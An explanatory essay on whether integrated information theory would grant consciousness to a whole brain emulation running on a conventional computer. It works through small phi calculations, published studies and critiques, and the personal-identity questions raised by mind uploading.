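# Integrated information theory and whole brain emulation: would an uploaded mind be conscious?

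## What is whole brain emulation, and what does integrated information theory measure?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into other hardware. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a model that reproduces the brain's behaviour and internal dynamics, and run that model on a computer. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. One use of the technique is uploading, which means emulating a particular person with the aim that the person continues as the emulation.

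Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. It holds that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Whether a system is conscious therefore depends on how its physical parts act on one another, so two systems can perform the same computation while only one is conscious. According to IIT, a perfect emulation of a human brain on a conventional computer (a machine whose clocked processor works on data fetched from memory) would behave exactly like the person but have almost no experience.

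### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal dynamics that lead to those results, at some chosen level of description.

Formally, suppose that a rule f gives the brain's next state from its present state and input. A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its states can be matched one-to-one with the brain's so that f is its update rule too. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could follow the original moment for moment. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour that the original might have shown under the same noise.

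Whole brain emulation has three stages. Technicians preserve the brain, slice it and image the slices. Software then traces the cells through the images, finds the synapses and estimates how each component behaves. This stage produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, but the model also needs the type of each cell and the properties of each synapse. Finally, a computer runs the model, together with a simulated body and probably simulated surroundings. The builders need a complete inventory of the parts and the local rules by which they change, but they don't need to understand how the brain produces thought.

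Scientists can already map every synapse of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Doing the same for the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the field's goals. Their executive summary, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, lists recording brain activity as a core capability alongside wiring and modelling. Recording is needed because preserved tissue shows how neurons connect but not how they fire. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

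Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail that the model might need. From about the third level down, each adds finer detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
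| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

An informal poll at the workshop put the likely requirement at levels 4 to 6, which would need scans with a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need levels 8 or 9. All of them assumed what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that at some level the finer detail stops mattering to what happens above it. For example, software that emulates an old computer tracks the bits and ignores the electric currents. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

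Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation "species generic" if it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, even if it doesn't match any particular person's brain. The standard for an individual emulation is stricter. Its activity must resemble that of one particular brain more than that of any other, and it must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. Uploading requires an individual emulation, but a simulation built from typical cell counts and average wiring could at best be species generic. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain.

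### The assumption that computation is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list three further criteria of success in the roadmap, then set them aside. An emulation might fill a person's social role so well that friends could not tell the difference. It might have the same kind of experiences as the original. And it might be the same person, or at least a continuation of that person.

The claim that an emulation could fill a person's social role needs no strong philosophical assumption, but the claim that it would have the person's experiences requires multiple realizability, the view that the same mental state can occur in physically different things. Advocates of uploading usually rely on a more specific view, computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware. If that is correct, a faithful emulation feels what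 the original would have felt, because it performs the same computations.

Roughly speaking, IIT combines multiple realizability with a rejection of computational functionalism. Its mathematics does not refer to carbon or cells. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory, in which everything about a physical system that bears on its consciousness follows from the probabilities with which its units change state. On this account, a silicon device with the right causal organisation would be as conscious as a brain. Whether running the right program gives a device that organisation is a separate question.

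### From experience to cause-effect power

IIT starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or behaviour and look for what produces experience. Tononi and his colleagues look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms, and translate each into a postulate, a requirement on physical systems. The translation relies on defining physical existence as cause-effect power, the capacity of a system's parts, in their current state, to make a difference and to be affected.

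- **Existence.** There is an experience. Its physical basis must have cause-effect power.
- **Intrinsicality.** An experience exists for the one who has it. The system must have cause-effect power over itself, and its effects on the outside world do not count.
- **Information.** Every experience is a specific one. The system's current state must pick out one particular cause state and one particular effect state.
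- **Integration.** An experience is a single whole: nobody sees the left side of a room separately from the right. The system's cause-effect power must not reduce to that of separate parts.
- **Exclusion.** An experience is definite, with certain contents and no others. Its basis must be one definite set of units.
- **Composition.** An experience has structure, as when someone sees a book lying on a table. Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, and these must be able to overlap.

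Albantakis and colleagues regard the list as complete and the resulting requirements as necessary and sufficient for consciousness. However, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, note that exclusion, unlike the other axioms, is not obvious from introspection, although they find it a reasonable assumption. Albantakis and colleagues also derive each postulate from its axiom by "inference to a good explanation" rather than by deduction, so a critic can accept every axiom and still reject the physical requirements.

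### Two units that copy each other, and two in a chain

The calculation begins with a table of transition probabilities. To build it, an experimenter puts the system in each of its possible states and records the probability of each next state. The experimenter then uses the table to calculate system integrated information (φs), which measures how much of the system's cause-effect power over itself disappears when the system is cut at its weakest point.

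The smallest instructive case has two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step each unit takes on the other's present state with probability 3/4 and the opposite state with probability 1/4. Writing A's state before B's, with 1 for on, the table is:

| Now | Next: 11 | Next: 10 | Next: 01 | Next: 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
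| 01 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 00 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Suppose that both units are on. For each possible next state one computes

p × log₂(p / chance)

where p is the probability of that state given the present one, and chance is its average probability over all starting states (here always 1/4). The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the odds. The factor in front reduces the score when the probability is spread over many outcomes. The state with the highest score is 11, at 9/16 × log₂(9/4), or about 0.66. The unit is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability.

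The next step is to cut connections, replacing each one's signal with a coin toss. Cutting the connection from B to A means that A comes on with probability 1/2 while B still comes on with probability 3/4, so the probability of 11 falls from 9/16 to 3/8. Putting 3/8 in place of the chance probability in the same formula gives a loss of 0.33 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 1/4, for a loss of 0.66 ibits.

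To find the weakest point, we divide each cut's loss by the number of connections the cut could sever. Both kinds of cut lose 0.33 per connection. In a tie, the rule is to take the cut with the larger total loss, which is 0.66. We then repeat the procedure backwards in time, measuring how strongly the present state points to a particular past state, and φs is the smaller of the two results. In this symmetrical case the results are equal, so φs is about 0.66 ibits.

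If the connection from B to A is removed, B still copies A three times in four, but A's next state is a coin toss that B doesn't influence. This chain has some causal power over itself. When both units are on, 11 follows with probability 3/8, compared with 1/4 by chance, which gives about 0.22 ibits. But cutting the path from B to A, which replaces B's influence on A with noise, changes nothing because B already had no influence on A. The probability of 11 stays at 3/8, the ratio is 1, and its logarithm is zero. So φs is zero, and the chain does not count as one entity.

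This is why the theory uses cuts in one direction. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, explain that for each part of a system, the rest must both affect it and be affected by it. If any unit cannot send signals, directly or indirectly, to every other unit, φs is zero, no matter how many units the system has or how clever its output is.

The formula has changed recently. If A and B copied each other perfectly, they would score 2 ibits under the 2023 version, the most that two units can have. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, object that a perfectly deterministic system, left to itself, has only one possible next state, so it has no alternatives among which to make a difference. They add a ceiling of −log₂(p), which is zero when p is 1, so perfect copying now scores zero. The unreliable pair keeps its 0.66 because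 its ceiling is 0.83. This is a considerable change of direction, because only two years earlier Marshall and colleagues had named high determinism as a necessary condition for high φs.

### Why only one of several overlapping systems is conscious

Any sizeable network contains many overlapping groups with φs above zero. Without a further rule, each group would be conscious, and one brain would contain many nearly identical minds that share most of their neurons. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only the group with the highest φs among overlapping candidates is conscious. IIT calls this group a complex.

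Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units. Two of them together have a φs of 0.17 ibits, all three have 0.13, and one of the pair alone has 0.04. The pair is the complex because its φs is the highest. The trio is also integrated, and an outside observer might well treat it as a single machine, but under IIT it has no experience of its own.

Whether a system counts as a complex therefore depends on how its φs compares with that of its neighbours, and there is no absolute threshold. Marshall and colleagues show this with eight units that split into three separate complexes: a single unit that acts strongly on itself, with a φs of 0.49, a ring of five at 0.12, and a noisy pair at 0.06. Adding the ring's units one at a time increases the group's causal power over itself at each step, but φs stays low through the first four units because a cut can always separate the newest one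 without touching a strong connection. The fifth unit closes the loop and removes this weak point, so φs rises sharply. Adding any of the three outside units creates a new weak point and lowers φs again.

Albantakis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. The brain as a whole is integrated, but they think a densely connected region, mainly towards the back of the cortex, may have a much higher φs than any other part. That region would be the conscious one, and the rest of the brain would serve as background.

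### Units larger than their parts

Exclusion also determines the size of the units. One can describe a brain as regions, neurons or molecules, and follow it second by second or millisecond by millisecond. Each description has its own transition table and therefore its own φs. Under the theory, the description that counts is again the one with the highest φs.

A system can have a higher φs when described in coarse units than in fine ones. Mayner and colleagues use two units, each of which very probably switches on if both are on now, and very probably switches off otherwise. Whether one unit is on or neither is makes little difference to what happens next. The pair can therefore be treated as a single larger unit that is on when both members are on and off in the other three cases. This loses little information and concentrates the probabilities on fewer states. With error rates above 9.6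 per cent, the larger unit has a higher φs than the two small ones. Below that rate the small ones have the higher φs, because the larger unit becomes too predictable under the new ceiling. In an earlier analysis without the ceiling, the larger unit still had the higher φs at an error rate of 5 per cent.

A group qualifies only if its members together form a more integrated system than any system made from only some of them. Without this requirement, a theorist could invent powerful units out of parts that barely interact. This rule about larger units allows IIT to treat neurons as the units of a brain, even though each neuron contains countless molecules. It also means that an analysis of a computer has to consider groups of transistors as well as single ones.

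### The structure that is the experience

φs settles where a conscious system begins and ends. What the system experiences, and how much, depends on a further step. Within the complex one examines every subset of units and asks whether it has a cause and an effect that do not reduce to those of its parts. Each subset that passes is a distinction. Where the causes or effects of distinctions concern the same units in the same state, they form relations. All the distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure, which according to IIT is identical to the experience. Φ, with a capital letter, is the sum of their integrated information.

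The pair of mutual copiers has a very small Φ-structure. A has a cause and an effect in B, and B has a cause and an effect in A. A and B together add nothing, since their joint effect is just their two separate effects. The structure therefore has two distinctions, each with one relation between its cause and its effect. Under the 2023 definitions, each of these four items contributes about 0.44 ibits, so Φ is about 1.75.

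More units do not guarantee much more Φ. In an example by Albantakis and colleagues, six units that copy one another around a ring have a fairly high φs of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65. Another six units, connected in a lattice where each responds to a different mixture of the others, have 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

Silent units also contribute, because the transition table covers what a unit would do, not just what it is doing. In a network of five units with a Φ of 22.26, Albantakis and colleagues switched one unit off, and Φ fell somewhat. When they instead froze the unit off so that it could no longer switch on, Φ dropped to 3.35. The activity at that moment was the same in both cases. Proponents accept that a cortex in good working order could therefore support an experience while almost none of its neurons were firing.

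All these figures come from model networks with a handful of units. The number of possible distinctions doubles with each added unit, and the number of possible relations grows far faster. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that it is not well defined for such systems. IIT's proponents instead judge a brain or a computer by its wiring, looking for the loops that raise φs and the one-way links and weak points that destroy it.

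## Why does the theory deny experience to a perfect emulation on a conventional computer?

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) judged a computer by its wiring in this way and reached IIT's best-known conclusion about emulation, that a digital computer would "experience next to nothing" even while it faithfully simulated a human brain. Their claim covers a simulation of the biophysics of neurons and synapses as well as the person's behaviour, so it applies to whole brain emulation even at a fine level of detail.

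Part of their argument is that simulated neurons are merely virtual and have no causal power of their own, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. The analogy proves little by itself, because it assumes that experience resembles gravity. A functionalist thinks experience is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

The computer is as real as a brain and might be conscious in its own right. Finding out would require treating its transistors as units and looking for complexes among them. Tononi and Koch wrote that they "suspect" such a machine would break up into many tiny complexes. Digital components have few inputs and outputs, whereas a cortical neuron typically connects to thousands of others. The components' causal power also probably peaks at the speed of the computer's clock, far faster than anything in the simulated brain.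 Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, similarly concluded that the computer "would likely not form one causal entity". In both papers, the claim about computers rested on general features of circuit design.

### A four-unit system and the computer that copies it

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a small stored-program computer, had it simulate an even smaller system, and calculated the integrated information of both. They revised the paper in 2025, and Marshall, Findlay and colleagues later summarised the method and results in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

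The target system has four binary units, P, Q, R and S, and the computer has 117. Four of the computer's data registers hold the target's current state, and other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's transition table. A multiplexer (a circuit that selects one of many stored values) combines the current state with the program to produce the next state. Buffers hold the result until the clock triggers the data registers to load it. Each cycle takes the computer eight updates and reproduces one step of the target.

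The two systems pass through the same sequence of states for as long as they run. The computer's register states match the target's one-to-one and follow the same rule, so the computer reproduces the target's internal states as well as its outputs. This is what Sandberg and Bostrom require of an emulation.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
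| φs of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | at most 6 in each complex |

The zero for the whole computer is the least informative figure, because a single part that receives no signals is enough to produce it. An ordinary clock is such a part, since it drives the registers and nothing drives it. If a surgeon wired a one-way sensor to someone's brain, the brain and sensor together would also score zero, but the person would be no less conscious. Under IIT, whether the emulation is conscious depends on whether some large group of units inside the machine forms a complex, as IIT's proponents think part of the cortex does inside the brain.

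Findlay and colleagues found no such group. The computer divides into 24 complexes, each with few distinctions and relations, whereas the target's four units form one complex with many of both. Even the computer's largest complex has a lower Φ than the simple ring of six units described earlier (7.65). The result held across the computer's different states.

According to IIT, two systems can be functionally equivalent but differ in what they experience. Albantakis and Tononi illustrate this with a dot on a blank screen. A person can fix their eyes on the dot, and a camera can be built to point at it. The person also sees an extended space around the dot, full of places that lie next to or inside one another. Pointing at the dot doesn't require a structure like that, so the camera's success is no evidence that it has one.

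### Why a different program makes so little difference

A computer stores a program as a pattern of on and off states in its memory. Loading another program changes this pattern but not the wiring. Under IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's units would respond to one another, and that depends mostly on the wiring.

A computer's hardware fixes most of its causal structure, but a program could in principle open some causal paths and close others, because the state of one unit can decide whether a signal gets through a gate. To test whether the program makes a difference, Findlay and colleagues reprogrammed the computer to simulate a second target, four units called W, X, Y and Z that follow Rule 110, and repeated the calculation.

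Rule 110 is a recipe for updating a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. It turns white if all three are black, all three are white, or only the left-hand one is black. Otherwise it turns black. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) lists Rule 110 among the Turing-universal systems, which means that a long enough row with the right starting pattern could in principle carry out any computation, including a brain emulation. A row of four cells has only 16 states and can't do much.

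The second target's Φ-structure differed substantially from the first's. The computer's complexes stayed as small and simple as before, although it now reproduced quite different behaviour. On this evidence, better software would not help an emulation. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already called IIT "a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism" because, under the theory, even a flawless simulation of a human brain is just another program.

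### Regrouping the parts into larger units

IIT allows for larger units and longer time steps. If we group the computer's 117 units suitably and look at it only once every eight updates, its transition table should match the target's, and one might expect φs to match too.

Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's cause-effect structure when one groups its parts into larger units. A group counts as a unit only if it is itself integrated, and the groups that qualify do not correspond to the parts that do the simulating. Bottlenecks in the computer's design also rule out a complex with high Φ.

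A single large unit that stands for P would need both the register that stores P's state and the circuits that work out its next state. But the same multiplexer and clock also serve Q, R and S, so they can't belong to P's unit alone. If we leave them out and keep only the four registers, P's register can affect Q's only through parts outside the system, whereas the target's units act on one another directly. The procedure for larger units, as Mayner and colleagues summarise it, begins by discounting connections extrinsic to the system, so this indirect influence would not count.

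In an emulated brain the sharing would be more extreme. One arithmetic circuit would calculate the voltages of millions of neurons, one after another. The only lasting hardware corresponding to a particular neuron would be the memory cells that hold its numbers.

### "Next to nothing" and nothing

Each of the computer's 24 complexes has some Φ, so under IIT each has a minimal experience. Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor connected to a memory element has a trace of experience, whose only content would be "this rather than not this". They compare such cases to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat but is in practice as cold as anything gets.

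These traces of experience would not belong to the emulated person. No complex in the machine corresponds to the conscious part of the person's brain, and IIT does not combine separate complexes into one subject. Two people in conversation form a system with some integration, for example, but Tononi and Koch deny that a third mind arises from the pair. A bigger computer of the same design would contain more small complexes, but not a richer one. It is therefore more precise to say that the hardware contains many subjects with almost no experience, none of which is the emulated person, than to say that the emulation experiences almost nothing.

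This helps to explain why *AI and Consciousness* can describe IIT as a liberal theory, on which some current AI systems are already at least a little conscious. The theory requires very little for a system to have some experience, but much more for it to have experience like a person's, and no program can make a machine meet that higher requirement.

The theory assigns no experience at all to systems with no integration anywhere, such as a network in which signals only travel forwards. Albantakis and Tononi point out that any computation could in principle be arranged this way, though doing so would often be impractical. According to the theory, such a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour without experiencing anything. Today's digital computers contain feedback, so their case is less clear.

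The 2025 revision of φs may nevertheless push the scores of conventional computers towards zero. Under Mayner and colleagues' new ceiling, a system whose next state is certain scores zero, and chip designers work hard to make the next state certain. The revision would also remove the demonstration's contrast between the four-unit target and the computer simulating it. Both run through fixed sequences of states, so both would now score zero at the level of their basic units.

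The published figures therefore apply to the earlier version of the theory. Marshall and colleagues now treat indeterminism as essential to consciousness, and they propose to include randomness in both the target and the next machine they analyse. A real chip might still score slightly above zero because its transistors are not perfectly reliable. Mayner and colleagues also note that large units can be unpredictable even when their small parts are not, because grouping the parts discards some of the detail that determines what happens next. Until someone repeats the comparison with noisy units, it supports the 2023 theory better than the current one.

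### From 117 units to a supercomputer

Using the 2023 definitions, Findlay and colleagues calculated that one machine of one design exactly reproduces the states of a system of four binary units without reproducing its cause-effect structure. If IIT is true, this one case refutes the general claim that systems with the same function must have the same experience. It does not establish that every computer with the same function as another system would differ from it in experience, and an emulated human brain is vastly larger than the system they studied.

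For larger machines, Marshall and colleagues argue from the computer's design. Engineers could enlarge the computer until it could simulate any system to any desired precision, but influence would still have to pass through a few central pathways, and the modules on either side would still interact little. These features break up the small version, so adding hardware would produce more small complexes. This inference is reasonable if enlarging the machine just adds more of the same parts. Findlay and colleagues are more guarded about brains, concluding that a computer could simulate human behaviour without human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

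But nobody would run a human emulation on a scaled-up version of this machine. An emulation would need a supercomputer with many processors working in parallel, probably including graphics processors, each with thousands of arithmetic units. Such machines still fetch data from memory in time with a clock, and Tononi and Koch's point about components with few inputs and outputs applies to them too. However, they do not send all their traffic through one central path, and the network connecting their processors contains loops. Fragmentation still seems the most likely result under IIT, but this is only an expectation. Even Findlay and colleagues' 117 units are idealised logic elements, not physical transistors.

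A system of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible subsets, far too many to check one by one. Marshall and colleagues explain that the bottlenecks allowed shortcuts that made the calculation manageable. A machine without bottlenecks would need the full calculation. The method is therefore more practical for machines that should score low under the theory than for those that might score high.

To analyze larger systems, Marshall and colleagues propose estimating φs from a sample of states and cuts, with a margin of error, and checking the estimates on networks small enough to compute φs exactly. They note that no one has yet systematically validated the existing approximations. Their conclusion applies only to classical, modular computers, and they leave open what φs neuromorphic or quantum computers would have.

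### Could the simulation have the right organisation after all?

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, challenge IIT's conclusion without disputing any of the numbers. They agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on something intrinsic to a physical system, not on how an observer describes it. But they argue that calling a machine a simulation doesn't settle whether it has that intrinsic feature. A computer might represent a brain to its users and also physically have the causal organisation that made the brain conscious.

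Their example is a system with two binary variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step x takes on the value of y, while y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. Kanai and Ma then compare three machines that all give the same outputs:

- The register machine keeps x and y in two registers and rewrites them at each step.
- The unfolded machine lays the calculation out as a long chain of gates, with a fresh component for every value at every step.
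- The table machine looks up the right output in a list of all possible input histories.

Suppose that an experimenter forces y to stay at 1. In the register machine, the experimenter holds one register fixed, and everything else responds as it would in the original. In the unfolded machine, the experimenter would have to fix a series of components, because no single component corresponds to y throughout. The table machine need not contain anything that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the register machine realises the original's organisation. Their general criterion requires that the states of two systems can be matched so that every intervention has the same consequences in both. The matched states must also be real causal distinctions in the hardware, so an observer can't create a match just by labelling states.

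The registers in their example can be ordinary clocked memory cells, so the argument bears closely on Findlay and colleagues' computer. If someone switches on P's register between cycles, then eight updates later the four registers will hold the state that the target would have reached with P on. Judged by its registers, the computer plausibly meets Kanai and Ma's criterion, even though it contains only fragments according to IIT.

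Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on organisation of this kind, a machine that realises a conscious brain's organisation will be conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They aim to make critics of simulated consciousness specify which structure the simulation lacks. They do not claim that any digital computer meets the criterion for a human brain, or that IIT is false.

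According to IIT's defenders, the computer lacks a large set of physical units that affect one another as an irreducible whole. Kanai and Ma object that this answer treats the hardware parts as the units, which is a choice made by an outside observer. The machine's natural units might instead be combinations of hardware variables, such as weighted mixtures of many of them. A defender can reply that IIT does not fix the size of its units in advance, but this covers groups of parts and not mixtures. Kanai and Ma suggest that IIT could be applied to mixtures too, and doing that calculation would test their objection directly.

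The argument over units stems from a disagreement about what causal organisation is. For Kanai and Ma, it is what would happen under each possible intervention. It doesn't matter to them that P's influence on Q travels through a shared multiplexer, as long as changing P's register changes Q's in the right way. For IIT the route matters, because an experience belongs to the particular units that have power over one another, and here much of that power lies in the shared circuits. The calculation can't show which view is right, because it assumes IIT's, while Kanai and Ma's theorem assumes the opposite one.

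Kanai and Ma also differ from Findlay and colleagues over exclusion. They leave open the possibility that a system is conscious at several levels at once, in which case an emulation could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever happened among the transistors. They conclude that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion is true. But giving up exclusion would not be enough to make Findlay and colleagues' computer conscious, because exclusion only matters for systems that have some φs, and the whole computer has none at the level of its 117 units. Kanai and Ma would also need to choose different units.

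Exclusion at least gives IIT a rule for choosing the level that counts. Kanai and Ma have no such rule and describe the choice as an open problem. Without a rule, their criterion can show that two systems share an organisation at a chosen level, but not whether experience depends on that level.

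## Would a person survive being uploaded to a conventional computer?

If IIT is right about conventional computers, a person who has their brain scanned in the hope of continuing as an emulation will leave behind a machine that acts like them but feels nothing, which many people would call death. However, whether an emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person are separate questions.

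Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates consciousness from personal identity by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same conscious states, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not save him. An emulation could likewise be fully conscious and still be a different person. A person also seems able to survive without being conscious, since someone in dreamless sleep experiences nothing and is still the same person.

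### What each account of survival requires

According to psychological accounts, a person survives if some later being inherits their memories, intentions and character in the right way. According to biological accounts, a person survives only if their living brain or organism does. Other accounts require continuity of experience, meaning an unbroken stream of consciousness or, to allow for sleep and anaesthesia, an unbroken capacity for it.

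Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38 per cent of respondents considered this survival and 31 per cent considered it death. The survey did not include a question about uploading.

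On a biological account, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person whether or not the emulation is conscious, so IIT adds no further reason to refuse uploading. Animalism, the view that each of us is essentially a human animal, even allows a person to go on existing after losing all experience, a loss Gottlieb calls "zombification" in *Persistence Without Personhood*. But the person would not survive as an unconscious emulation, because an animalist's zombie must still be a living human body.

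If survival requires continuity of experience, IIT implies that a person would not survive being uploaded, because their stream of experience ends with the brain and nothing in the computer continues it. Gottlieb argues that even an unbroken stream would not be enough for someone to survive as the same person.

The answer is less clear on psychological accounts, because it depends on what a memory is. The emulation has all the person's memories if a memory is a stored state that shapes what someone later says and does, but it has none if remembering a holiday, for example, means experiencing some of it again. People ordinarily have both the stored state and the experience, so psychological theorists rarely have to choose between these two views of memory.

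In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, a master's thesis that defends uploading, Brown (2024) considers the argument that an unconscious emulation could be the same person as the original, just as someone asleep or in a coma is still the same person. He doubts that this would count as survival, and replies that even if it did, it would lack what makes survival worthwhile. Chalmers similarly describes such an outcome as at best "a sort of zombified existence". Brown's reply holds under any definition of a person. The comparison with sleep is also weak because a sleeper can wake up, whereas under IIT the emulation never will.

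The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care about psychological continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Suppose that surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies, and both patients wake up. They can't both be identical to the original person, because they are not identical to each other. Yet the original person has hardly suffered something as bad as death. Relation R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors.

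Both patients in this example are conscious. If relation R requires only stored memories and working intentions, an unconscious emulation has it in full, and R can't be all that matters. A parent might still want the emulation to exist so that it could look after the children and finish a half-written book, but that is more like a reason to make a will than a reason to want to live longer.

### The copy problem

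Even if IIT is wrong and the emulation is conscious, the person might not survive. Chalmers supposes that a scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

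One reply is that a person survives as the later being most closely connected to them, if the connection is close enough. On this closest-continuer account, which Brown adopts, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity then depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to follow Parfit and say that Dave survives as both. He also argues that replacing a brain with electronics bit by bit would preserve the person, and that this process can be sped up in small steps until it amounts to instant uploading. He is instinctively optimistic, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

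Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who contributed to the same 2014 volume, are more pessimistic. They doubt that sudden destructive uploading would preserve a person or even produce a continuation of one, and think gradual uploading faces the same problems. One reason for such pessimism is that ordinary objects persist by following a continuous path through space and time. A scan breaks that path because it transfers only information, which technicians could send to fifty computers as easily as to one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* favours only gradual uploading, because the two procedures differ in immanent causation, the way a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones.

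In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, Michael Cerullo argues that every position on copies has bizarre consequences, so the sceptical one is no closer to common sense than the others. He believes that identity can branch, and cites patients whose surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients are weaker evidence than he suggests, because each half is still part of the original brain. Even if their identity did branch, that would not show that identity can branch into a copy made of something else.

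IIT makes the copy problem much simpler for conventional computers. After a harmless scan, only BioDave has more than negligible experience, so Dave can't survive consciously as both. DigiDave competes with BioDave only over property, such as Dave's house. The full problem returns if the emulation runs on hardware that can be conscious according to IIT.

### Koch's case against uploading

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author on the 2015 paper about computers, has argued against uploading for years. *Then I Am Myself the World* (Koch, 2024) discusses the subject in a chapter on the future of consciousness. In a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, Koch said that a simulation built from his brain's wiring might mimic him perfectly, including his accent, but would be "a deep fake".

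Koch asked Carroll why nobody fears that a computer simulating a black hole will suck them in. Carroll answered that simulated particles do fall into the simulated black hole. A functionalist can build on this by arguing that an emulated person, like a dreamer, doesn't need to affect the outside world to feel something. The black hole analogy has the same weakness as Tononi and Koch's simulated star.

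Koch's other argument, about wiring, carries more weight. In an interview for Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), he contrasted sparsely connected transistors with densely connected neurons, as he and Tononi had in 2015. In Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (2026), he repeated that under IIT, a system's structure determines whether it is conscious, and no test of its function can settle the matter. This argument is only as strong as IIT, and it concerns only consciousness. Koch accepts that a machine built like a brain could have human-level consciousness, so his objection leaves open whether a person could survive by moving to one.

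### What happens to a person in dreamless sleep?

Koch told both Carroll and Nautilus that people in deep sleep do not exist for themselves, although others can still see their bodies. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, likewise count the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep among the basic facts that the theory explains. In IIT's terms, the large complex in the cortex breaks up, and another forms when the sleeper dreams or wakes. Without some reason to count the new complex as the same subject, IIT would imply that people die each time they fall into dreamless sleep.

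IIT's mathematics identifies complexes by comparing overlapping candidates at a given moment, and it has no rule that links today's complex to yesterday's. Tononi and Boly hold that conscious entities exist "here and now" as structures, not as processes, and that the meaning of an experience depends on the brain's present state and connections, not on their history. It follows that the feeling of having been here yesterday is part of today's structure, and that a perfect duplicate built overnight would have the same feeling.

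Koch has considered a related case, in which engineers link two brains so thoroughly that a single complex spans both. In a passage that GeekWire quotes, he writes that "we cease to exist" from our own perspectives and that a new mind is born. He evidently doesn't think that living tissue is enough for a person to survive, since all the neurons are still alive. But if people die whenever their complex ends, they also die in dreamless sleep. He could avoid this by saying that a person lasts as long as their brain can form its own complex again. A sleeper would then survive, and two people whose brains had merged might both return if someone cut the link.

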